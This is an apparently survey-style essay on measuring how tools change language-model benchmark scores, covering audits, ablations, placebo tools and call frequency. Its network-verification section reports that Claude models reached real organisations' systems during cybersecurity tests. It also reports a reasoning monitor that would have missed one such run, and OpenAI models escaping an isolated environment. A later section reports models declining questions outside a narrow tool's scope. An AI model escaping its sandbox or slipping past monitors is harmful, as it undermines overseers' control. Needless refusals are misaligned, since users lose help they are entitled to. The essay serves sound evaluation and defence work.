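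Long arithmetic can expose a hidden calculator or code tool, but the numbers must be much longer than they once were. Srivastava and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a model to compute with numbers of ten or more digits. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products, which a current reasoning model can write out in its hidden reasoning, while multiplying two 200-digit numbers takes 40,000. If reasoning and answer together are capped at 2,000 tokens, the model has room to copy the numbers into a tool call and report a 400-digit result, but not to do the working. A correct product is then very strong evidence of a tool, but an incorrect one doesn't rule a tool out, because the model may have guessed instead of calling it.

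### Audits of the model behind an API

Published audits have concentrated on a related question, whether the provider is running the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. The advertised model assigns a probability to each possible output for a prompt, and the auditor, who sees only outputs, has to decide whether they come from that distribution. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, and the provider may have switched models unintentionally.

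*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to resell access to official models, used in 187 academic papers. It audited three of them and found widespread differences in behaviour from the official APIs, as well as evidence that some endpoints served a different model from the one they advertised.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) identifies models using questions at the edge of their knowledge, including questions that a model reliably gets wrong in the same way. In tests on 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six commercial platforms as inconsistent with the advertised models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the reference answers existed, so evaluators who use a reseller have little reason not to run one.

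A mismatch still isn't proof of a different model. A hidden search tool would presumably correct some of those reliable errors, and the audit would then flag the right model with an undeclared tool. *API-TAIL* (2026) emphasises that default system prompts and sampling settings also change a model's output. Its method relies on such settings shifting a whole batch of responses together, whereas a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model produces a few responses that remain unusual. No single response can reveal this partial substitution, and a check at the start of the test could easily miss it, so an evaluator who wants to detect it has to spread audit questions through the test.

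### Verifying the network

When the tools run on the evaluator's own machines, network access needs a separate check. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations run the model in a closed environment and state this in the prompt. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July 2026 and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

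The first review missed a run from January 2026, which went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's fuller account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added this seventh run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious.

Every one of these runs was labeled with the wrong regime, and reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed it, since a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Even the right transcript could mislead a reader, because a model's account of its own network access is poor evidence, especially when the prompt has made claims about that access. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic later found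 that a new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed this run because the monitor treated those statements as true. Anthropic had concluded in July that the models believed they were in a simulation, but withdrew that claim in September as too strong.

Anthropic's list of precautions includes checking every route to the internet before the tests begin, monitoring runs as they happen and reviewing network logs more thoroughly. To check the routes, the evaluator can reuse the unique web page, trying to open it from every machine the model can use before scoring starts. Any visit in the server log means the environment isn't closed, but a failed attempt rules out only the route tested. OpenAI disclosed in the same month that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which no connection test would have found. The evaluator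 therefore also needs to log outgoing connections throughout each run, and to exclude or relabel any run that contacted an address outside the declared settings.

These logs record only traffic on the evaluator's network, so they miss any search the provider runs on its own servers. To detect those searches, the evaluator has to rely on the response fields, the probes and the provider's own statements. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running it on an offline machine. Srivastava and colleagues could confirm that their open models used no tools, but they could not do so for GPT-4.

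## Measuring what an available tool changes

Once the settings are confirmed, a model's regime gain shows whether the tools helped overall but not why, because switching on a tool changes several things at once. The prompt gets longer and often requires a particular format. The model may write tool calls instead of reasoning, and it reads whatever the tool returns. The regime gain is zero if a calculator corrects 20 answers in 100 but the required format causes 20 new mistakes, and it is also zero if the model never uses the calculator.

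### The four-condition chain

To separate these effects, an evaluator can introduce them one at a time and score the model after each. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this with two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The only tool was a calculator. The study took 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and made four extra versions of each by adding distracting sentences. In one question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. One distracting version adds that Marcus sold clips to different customers last summer, but the answer is 72 in every version.

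| Condition | What the model has | Qwen3-4B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | A plain prompt, with step-by-step working and no tools | 85.44 |
| Format only | A prompt in function-calling style, still without tools | 84.84 |
| No-information tools | A calculator that accepts calls but returns nothing useful | 30.64 |
| Working tools | A calculator that returns real results | 52.08 |

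Each step down the table adds one component, and the difference between neighbouring scores is that component's effect:

- Format: 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60
- Calling protocol: 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20
- Real results: 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44

The total effect of the tools is the sum of the three:

*A*(working tools) − *A*(ordinary reasoning) = Δ_format + Δ_protocol + Δ_results

where *A* is accuracy. For Qwen3-4B this gives −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points. On this reading, the calculator's results were worth 21 points, but having to request them cost the model 54. The parts always add up exactly, because the two middle scores cancel, so the exact sum is no evidence that the labels are right.

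The same calculation for all three models on arithmetic and HotpotQA gives the following effects, in percentage points. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, and the tools for that task let the models search and read sentences, compare values and calculate.

| Task and model | Format | Protocol | Results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
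| Arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

Every total is negative, but the HotpotQA losses are much smaller than the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad step ruins a chain of arithmetic, whereas a model can often recover from a failed search using partial evidence or what it already knows. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B's answers had to match the key exactly, while the other two models' replies only had to contain the right answer, so Qwen3-4B's larger protocol loss there may partly reflect how it phrased its answers.

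The paper's detailed results don't support its account of the arithmetic losses as a weakness of tools under distraction. On the original questions, with no added text, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% by ordinary reasoning and 51.2% with the calculator, a gap of 39.8 points, which is larger than the average of 33.36. The other two models also lost slightly more on the original questions than on average.

### Whether the model needed the tool

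A tool may produce a positive results term by helping with cases that the model could have solved without it. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues took the cases that a model got right with working tools but wrong with no-information tools, and counted how many it had also solved by ordinary reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on arithmetic, 673 of 2,500 cases fit this pattern, and the model had solved 603 of them (89.6%) by ordinary reasoning, leaving only 70 that needed the calculator. The share was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

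These percentages are less informative than they look. Qwen3-4B solved 85.44% of all the arithmetic cases unaided, so a random selection of cases would overlap by about 85%. The 89.6% overlap mostly reflects how easy the questions were for the model. The HotpotQA overlaps are more informative because they were far below the models' unaided scores, at 67.2% against 84.15% for Qwen3-32B and 56.1% against 87.06% for GPT-4.1-mini. The tools were helping disproportionately on questions that these models could not otherwise answer, although there were fewer than 60 such cases for each model. Evaluators who report an overlap should print the model's no-tool accuracy beside it.

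### Damage from useless results

Calling the −54.20 a protocol cost assumes that a tool that returns no information has no effect of its own, which is doubtful in this experiment. The tool-using solver's prompt required calculator calls for all arithmetic and included the instruction "do NOT compute in your head". A model that followed the prompt had no permitted way to reach an answer once the calculator returned nothing useful, so the 30.64% score partly measures obedience to the prompt.

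A working calculator never puts the model in that position. Suppose 20 points of the fall came from useless results and would not occur with real ones. The protocol cost would then be −34.20 and the gain from real results only +1.44. The total would still be −33.36, because the no-information score affects only how the total is split.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a condition in which the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. Qwen3-4B scored 89.20%, slightly higher than with ordinary reasoning, so making the call cannot by itself lower its score by 54 points. But GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.24% in this condition, against 90.72% when it reasoned without tools. This drop is better evidence that making the call can itself lower a score than anything in the four-condition chain.

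The prompts also differed in ways that have little to do with tools. The ordinary-reasoning prompt required the reasoning before the answer, while the tool-using solver had to give the answer first and the explanation last. With the working calculator, the models averaged between 1.05 and 1.45 calls per question, on problems that usually need several steps. The most common failure was too little calculation, which accounted for 58.4% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 69.8% of Qwen3-32B's. Zhang and colleagues then had the model reason in words first and trained a small classifier to decide when it should do another calculation. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 50.64% to 74.88%, which closed about three quarters of the gap. Much of the original loss evidently came from this particular prompt and loop.

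A different no-information tool causes much smaller losses for some models. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models tools that returned "no information" for every call. The question wordings didn't mention tools, and the models could answer without calling one. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the models on 336 mathematics problems, for which the working tools were a calculator and an equation solver.

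| Model | Reasoning, no tools | No-information tools | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 79 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85 | 84 | 86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 20 | 30 |

With useless tools, Qwen3-8B scored 3 points lower and Gemma scored 1 point lower. Qwen3-30B-A3B dropped 15 points, but it dropped just as much with working tools, so misleading results can't be the whole explanation. Something else in the tool loop lowered its score. It could be the calling format or the limit of 256 tokens per step, but this design doesn't separate the two.

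On questions about financial tables, the control introduced a new problem, because four models kept calling the empty tools until they hit the call limit in 17% to 68% of runs. Many of those runs would presumably have ended sooner if the tools had returned the needed figure. Switching Llama-3.1-8B to its built-in function-calling format cut its share of such runs from 61% to 8%, but Qwen3-8B still hit the limit in 44%. Evaluators who use a no-information tool should count these runs and report them next to the score.

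An evaluator can avoid useless results altogether with a supplied-report condition, which puts the tool's output in the prompt and gives the model nothing to call. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with questions about molecules, such as how many heavy atoms one contains. Qwen3-8B scored 52% by reasoning, 44% with empty tools, 92% with working tools and 99% with the report supplied, so the improvement clearly came from the tools' output. Most of the 7-point gap between working tools and the supplied report arose because the model sometimes didn't call the tool, which depended on how the question was worded.

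### Placebo tools that return random code

A tool that returns no useful information does least harm when the model has other ways to get the answer. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) tested nine small open models on finding the functions that need changing to fix a software problem. All the agents could search text and read files. Some also had structural tools, which search code by meaning or follow links between functions. In the placebo condition, these extra tools had the same names, descriptions and output format but returned random functions from the same codebase. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and tests before looking at the results, and ran each of the 500 tasks five times per condition.

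The real tools raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 11.4% to 21.4%. The placebo changed most models' success rates by at most 1.1 points, so nearly all the gain came from what the tools returned. But it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's rate by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B's by 4.4, so comparing real tools with the placebo overstates how much the real tools help these two small models. Some models also came across the right code less often with the placebo, apparently because random functions drew them away from useful searches.

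These small effects are consistent with the large ones in arithmetic. Every agent in Bellam's experiment was already calling tools, so any general loss in performance from calling them was present on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out. The placebo measures only the effect of adding more tools to an agent.

Bellam also ran a finer control that kept the structural tools' real output and replaced only the lines showing the correct functions. This removed 76% to 122% of the gain in the four models for which the share could be estimated. A share above 100% means the model did worse than without the extra tools. An evaluator who knows the right answer to each task can build this control easily, and it is less likely than random output to mislead a model.

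A tool may also help because calling it gives the model extra turns to think. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested this by switching off code execution partway through a task, keeping the conversation so far, and letting the models try again up to three times. They got the next step right in 0% to 0.4% of attempts, no better than guessing among 220 options, so the extra turns did not help without code execution.

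### Tools that the question does not need

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, avoided fake results by choosing questions that a working tool cannot answer. They wrote 500 pairs of questions across ten subjects, each with one tool. In one weather pair, for example, the first question asks for the current weather in Paris, which needs the weather lookup. The other asks which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, which the lookup cannot answer and the model almost certainly knows. In the main comparison, a model answers the second kind of question with and without the tool.

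The six models answered 98.2% correctly without a tool and 63.5% with the irrelevant tool available. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, its call frequency (the share of runs with at least one call) and its score after the researchers added a short instruction to the system prompt.

| Model | No tool | Tool available | Call frequency | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
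| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |

Needless calls cannot explain most of Flash-Lite's wrong answers. It got 383 of the 500 questions wrong but called the tool in only 39 runs, so at least 344 of the wrong answers came from runs with no call. In one of these runs, it responded to a question about an anemometer by stating that it could only provide weather information, though it had identified the anemometer correctly when it had no tool. Llama, however, called the tool in 380 runs and got 310 answers wrong, so calls could account for all of its wrong answers.

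GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS is a fairly small open model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest Gemini in the test, lost about a third of its answers. Results also varied by subject, with a median score across models of 91% on measurement questions but 37% on indefinite integrals, where the tool computed definite integrals. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer, especially when the question is close to what the tool does.

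The effect of the added instruction supports that explanation. Paturi and colleagues call the instruction one sentence, but the version they print has four. It describes tools as optional and includes the sentence "Their availability does not limit your general knowledge". The instruction raised the average share of correct answers across the six models from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. But on questions that needed the tool, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 95.4% to 86.8% and reduced GPT-OSS 20B's tool use from 94.4% to 72.4% of runs. An evaluator who adds such an instruction has changed the configuration and should retest both kinds of question.

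Placing a successful tool call before the question also changed the results. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost 232 others that they had kept. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score moved by only 3.4 points, even though it recovered 64 answers and lost 81 others. Because gains and losses can offset each other in an overall score, evaluators should compare conditions question by question.

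The study ran each question once per condition and used a Gemini model to grade the answers, but neither is likely to produce a fall of 76 points. Its setting is a bigger limitation. A model whose only tool looks up the weather might reasonably be in a weather app, where the developer may want it to decline other topics. A general assistant with search and code execution has no such cue to decline, so its losses are probably smaller.

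### Evidence from newer models

Tools often raise the scores of stronger models, as they did for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains are largest when the answer depends on information the model did not learn in training. On *AgentHop* (2026), whose questions require following citations between scientific papers, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 48.6% without tools and 82.5% with all seven tools. It still scored 79.3% without keyword search, so most of the gain came from following references and reading the papers.

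Newer models can also lose accuracy when given a tool. In *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), search raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by an average of 25.9 points across eight systems. The table shows less encouraging results for three generations of OpenAI models, giving the regime gain in percentage points on three sets of 500 questions. The models had search for the first two sets and code execution for the third, Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems.

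| Model | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +30.8 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +9.6 | −6.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.8 | −9.2 | −8.4 |

GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on all three benchmarks. With 500 questions, its drop on SimpleQA could be due to chance, but the other two drops are less likely to be. Li and colleagues compared only two conditions, so the scores don't show whether the calling format, poor search results or the model's use of those results caused the drops. A no-information condition would have helped narrow down the cause.

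Access to a tool may affect a model's accuracy by making it reason less. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), access to mathematics tools cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning by 31% and its accuracy by 4.13 points. GPT-OSS-20B wrote almost as much reasoning as it did without the tools, and gained 3.96 points. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model skipped intermediate steps it needed on hard problems. Two models are not much evidence, but an evaluator can check for the same pattern by comparing the length of the reasoning with and without the tool.

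Tool quality also matters. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, where even the "no tools" agents could click and type in a browser. Human-written programming interfaces raised GPT-5's success rate from 36.5% to 49.9%. In a different harness, with tools written by the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 fell from 52.9% to 50.9%, while the still weaker GPT-5-nano rose from 24.4% to 28.6%. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. The human-written tools produced the largest gain but not the highest score, because GPT-5 did slightly better in the other harness without any tools.

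Strong coding agents seem less sensitive to which tools they have. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their normal tools, with a command shell but no file editor, and with a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points in every comparison, but costs varied much more. The single tool cut Claude Code's cost by 24.6% on computation tasks and Codex's by 19.9% on software repairs. Yang and colleagues interpret these results using the framework of Zhang and colleagues, but every agent could run code in all three conditions, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of moving from no tools to some.

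The calling format can still matter for recent models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared ordinary structured calls with programmatic ones, which the model makes by writing code, on 52 tasks that needed chains of 2 to 20 calls. Switching from structured to programmatic calls raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.8% to 94.2% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.5% to 73.1%. The difference for Opus is seven tasks, so its size is very uncertain. Still, evaluators should not assume that following a calling protocol no longer lowers scores, or that one format is fair for every model.

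*OpenVLHarness* (2026), which covers three GPT-6 models among others, warns against using logs to credit each available tool with the questions on which the model called it. The model chooses when to call a tool, perhaps on questions it finds harder, and it may use other tools on the same question. The study therefore compares each model's results with and without tools, first on the questions where it called a given tool and then on those where it didn't. If the two gains are about the same, that tool probably didn't cause them. If they differ, the evaluator still has to remove the tool and rerun the test to find out whether it was the cause.

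The losses measured on small and older models are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model will lose. Zhang and colleagues ran the full chain on no model stronger than Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, and their largest figure depends heavily on one prompt. However, the GPT-5.4 results show that stronger models can have losses too. Paturi and colleagues' test is small enough to repeat on any new model because it needs only 500 short questions, each asked with and without the tool.

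## Accounting for whether the model calls its tools

A model's tool-open score depends both on how much the tools help and on how often the model calls them.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They asked seven models to describe 500 entities that users had mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, and another model scored how factual the descriptions were. Each model did the task with web search unavailable, optional, and required. The table gives the scores for five of the models, in percent.

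| Model | No search | Search available | Search compulsory | Call frequency when available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 72 | 76 | 30 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 80 | 81 | 56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 70 | 70 | 83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 85 | 86 | 32 |

Mistral never searched when search was optional, so its regime gain was zero, but requiring it to search raised its score by 13 points. GPT-5.5's regime gain was also zero, even though it searched for about a third of the entities. Requiring it to search added only one point.

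Wu and colleagues also calculate that GPT-5.5 would have scored 94% by searching only when it helped, with searches on 39% of the entities. This figure overstates what better decisions could achieve because it takes the better of two answers to every question. When answers are noisy, the better of two would score higher on average than either run alone, even if the tool had no effect.

### Why runs with calls are a biased sample

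Comparing runs with and without calls can misstate a tool's effect, because the model may have called the tool mainly on the hardest questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with search available and searches on the 40 hardest. It gets 20 of those 40 right, and 57 of the other 60. With search turned off, it gets only 8 of the 40 right and again 57 of the 60, so search added 12 correct answers. Comparing the runs with a search (50% right) to the runs without one (95% right) would wrongly suggest that search lowers accuracy, because the model searched on the harder questions.

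Real logs show the same pattern. In *OpenVLHarness*, which tests models on questions about images, GPT-6 Astra opened a web page for 655 of the 23,700 questions. It scored 62.3% on those 655, compared with 28.9% on the same questions with tools closed. Without the tool-closed score, opening a page would look harmful, because the model scored 77.0% on the full set of questions.

Medical trials have a similar problem with patients who don't take their pills, since these patients may be sicker or more careless than those who do. The usual remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned the drug with everyone assigned the placebo, whether or not they took it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to trials that offer AI tools to workers. It notes that intention-to-treat estimates are typically smaller than estimates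 per use, because people who never adopt the tool dilute the effect.

For a language model, the equivalent is the regime gain over all questions, which should be the main result. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects whether models keep using tools, calculates it over 6,431 questions, including those the model answered directly. Evaluators also have an advantage over doctors, because a model can answer the same question under both regimes.

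The dilution is appropriate when the claim is about a product, since customers also get a model that sometimes fails to search. An evaluator who wants the tool's effect on the questions where the model uses it can divide the regime gain by the call frequency, but only if an available tool changes nothing when the model doesn't call it. In the invented example, dividing 12 points by 0.4 correctly gives 30, because search took the model from 8 right answers to 20 on the 40 hard questions. The irrelevant tools that Paturi and colleagues tested clearly violate the condition. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, dividing the 76-point loss by the call frequency of 7.8% would give a loss of 974 points on the questions where the model called a tool, on a scale of 100.

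### One question in five wordings

How often a model calls its tools can also change for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked their six open models every question in five wordings. The questions covered molecules, graphs (networks of linked points), musical scores, financial tables and mathematics, with 336 to 504 in each domain. The tools were ordinary programs that returned the same result whatever the wording.

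One question asks how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule contains. Under four of the five wordings, Qwen3-8B calls the tool that counts them and answers correctly. Under the other, which shows the molecule before the question, it starts counting in prose, runs out of tokens before calling the tool, and answers incorrectly. In the supplied-report condition, where the prompt already contains the tool's output, it answers correctly under all five wordings.

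To measure how much the wording affects a comparison between models A and B, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take the like-for-like difference *D*(*w*) under each wording *w* and calculate its range, the wording spread:

spread(A, B) = largest *D*(*w*) − smallest *D*(*w*)

The median spread for molecules was 0.17 when the models had tools and 0.02 when the reports were supplied. A spread of 0.17 could mean that A leads by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, with the other wordings in between.

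The molecule tools made the models more accurate but also made comparisons between them less stable. The table compares the spreads when the models had working tools with the spreads when they reasoned without tools. Each molecule question had four versions that used different notations for the molecule, so the 15 pairs of models give 60 comparisons for molecules.

| Domain | Comparisons | Wider with tools | Narrower with tools | Median change in spread |
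|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 60 | 37 | 2 | +0.12 |
| Graphs | 45 | 12 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Music | 45 | 17 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Tables | 45 | 15 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 5 | 0 | +0.04 |

A few models caused much of the widening. Every graph comparison that widened included Llama-3.1-8B, and every mathematics comparison that widened included Qwen3-30B-A3B. With tools, 4 of the 15 model pairs in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics changed order, with each model in the pair leading by more than five points under some wording. No pair changed order by that much when the models reasoned without tools. Even so, picking the best model under one wording and using it under the others lost an average of only three points of accuracy in music and less than one point elsewhere.

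The supplied-report condition shows whether the comparison is stable once every model has the information. In 150 comparisons across molecules, graphs and music, the comparison was never less stable with the reports supplied than when the models answered immediately without tools. Accuracy close to 100% could explain this by leaving little room for differences, but the result also held in music, where the models scored 57% to 60% with the reports supplied. It also held after the researchers replaced about a quarter of the molecule reports and a fifth of the graph reports with wrong ones.

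However, the condition removes the choice among tools as well as the decision to call one, because the researchers supplied the report that matched each type of question. The condition is also hard to construct when no single result answers the question, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not use it for tables or mathematics.

### From call frequency to accuracy

Let *c* be the call frequency, *a*₁ the accuracy of runs with a call and *a*₀ the accuracy of runs without one. Overall accuracy is then

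*A* = *a*₀ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

A model's overall accuracy is, by definition, the average of its accuracy in runs with a tool call and in runs without one, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time after a call and 45% of the time without one. If it calls the tool in 90% of runs, its accuracy is 45 + 0.9 × 53 = 92.7%. If a different wording lowers its call frequency to 60%, its accuracy falls to 45 + 0.6 × 53 = 76.8%. This is a drop of 15.9 points with no change in the model's knowledge or its ability to interpret the tool's output.

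The molecule results were close to this example. Under every wording, models were right in 97% to 100% of the runs in which they called a tool, so their overall accuracy rose and fell with how often they called one.

Usually *a*₁ and *a*₀ change with the wording as well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore split each change in accuracy into two parts, measured from reference values pooled across the five wordings (marked with bars):

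call-frequency part = (*c* − *c̄*) × ½[(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*ā*₁ − *ā*₀)]

conditional-accuracy part = total change − call-frequency part

The part due to call frequency is the change in call frequency multiplied by the average accuracy gap between runs with and without calls. The rest comes from changes in accuracy within each group.

The two parts always add up to the total change in accuracy, but they don't show what caused it. Suppose, with the 92.7% result as the reference, that another wording again lowers call frequency to 60%. This time the model skips only calls it didn't need, on questions it still answers correctly 98% of the time. Its overall accuracy stays at 92.7%, but the runs without calls now include these easy questions, which raises *a*₀ from 45% to about 85%. The formula gives a call-frequency part of −9.9 points and a conditional-accuracy part of +9.9, although skipping those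 calls made no difference to the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe the split as algebraic rather than causal.

They also calculate how much of the variation in the gap between two models is associated with the call-frequency part. The share was 94% for molecules, 75% for graphs and 57% for music, but only 6% for tables and 7% for mathematics. In the last two domains, the tools return intermediate values that the model still has to combine, so it also matters which tool the model calls and how it uses the result.

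A model's call frequency can also stay steady while its decisions on individual questions change. On graphs, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency varied by only 6 points across the wordings, but the model switched between calling and not calling on 38% of the questions.

### Changes that made calling steadier

Experiments that directly change whether a model calls its tools give better evidence about causes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three of the models on several modified versions of the molecule test. The table shows how much each model's call frequency varied across the wordings, in percentage points. The last column counts the comparisons in which the spread was wider than when the models answered immediately without tools.

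| Change | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token budget | 41 | 25 | not run | 4 of 4 |
| Same answer-format instruction in every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
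| Half of the tool reports wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |

Giving the models more tokens barely helped, so truncated answers don't explain most of the missed calls. The second tool description worked best, with all three models calling the tool in at least 94% of runs under almost any wording. In a group with Mistral-Small-24B in place of Phi-4, all three models called the tool every time when they used their built-in function-calling formats, and the number of wider comparisons fell from 10 of 12 to none.

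Corrupting half of the reports also removed the widening, because calling no longer helped the models much. They still called as unevenly as before, but this had less effect on their scores. An evaluator who sees a stable comparison should therefore check the call frequencies before concluding that the models use their tools consistently.

The built-in format was less successful elsewhere. For tables, it reduced the number of wider comparisons only from 6 of 9 to 4, and Mistral's call frequency still ranged from 28% to 90%. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's call frequency ranged from 24% to 84%, a much wider range than with plain-text calls. Larger models weren't necessarily steadier. Qwen2.5-72B called a molecule or graph tool in at most 3% of runs when told to give only the letter of the answer, and in at least 61% under the other wordings.

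The counts of comparisons with a wider spread are less certain than they appear in the tables. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked their significance test on simulated data in which tools had no effect on the spread. For one set of molecule comparisons, the test gave false positives 12% of the time before correction for multiple comparisons, instead of the intended 5%. A replacement test lowered the rate to about 7%, but neither test has been shown to work properly when two conditions differ in overall accuracy, as they do here. The researchers treat the counts as exploratory and base their conclusions on the size of the differences and on the interventions.

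Five wordings are also a small sample. When the analysis allowed for chance in the choice of both wordings and questions, only 6 of the 37 wider molecule comparisons remained clearly wider. A range also tends to grow as more wordings are added. With ten wordings, the molecule spreads with tools were typically 2.9 times as large, so 0.17 is not a general estimate.

The models are also older and smaller than current leading ones, and they ran without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's call frequency on molecules from 84% to 12%. The size of the effect in a current reasoning model is therefore unknown, but measuring that model's call frequency under a few wordings would be an easy first step.

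### Crediting one tool among several

When a model has many tools, an evaluator may want to know which ones helped. The table gives the per-tool comparison from *OpenVLHarness* for GPT-6 Astra and four of the nine tools, with scores in percent and gains in percentage points. Both scores cover only the questions where Astra called the tool.

| Tool | Questions with a call | No tools | With tools | Gain | Gain on questions without a call to this tool |
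|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening web pages | 655 | 28.9 | 62.3 | +33.4 | +10.3 |
| Image search | 1,766 | 47.9 | 74.1 | +26.1 | +5.1 |
| Locating objects | 15,488 | 73.6 | 77.9 | +4.3 | +5.1 |
| Writing code | 857 | 44.0 | 51.0 | +7.0 | +8.3 |

The last column is the control. Astra gained far more on questions where it used image search than on the others, so image search may well have caused the gain. It gained slightly less on questions where it wrote code than on the others, so the 7.0-point gain isn't evidence that the coding tool helped. The tool may still have helped, because the model may turn to code on questions where nothing else has worked.

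Astra wrote code on only 4% of the questions, so its gain on the rest should be almost the same as its overall gain of 6.2 points. The published gain for the control is 8.3 points, so the control evidently uses a different set of questions or weights them differently. Evaluators who copy this method should also report the number of questions in the control.

Another check compares scores with and without tool access on the questions where a model called no tools. If tool access alone has no effect, the two scores should match. Across five models, the differences ranged from −1.8 to +1.8 points, so tool access alone made little difference in this harness, unlike in Paturi and colleagues' test.

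### Tasks on which the agent never calls the tool

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a benchmark built to test whether a retrieval tool helps agents work on large codebases. One candidate task passed every check, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison because both arms had in effect received the same treatment. Such a task can still measure the agent's general ability.

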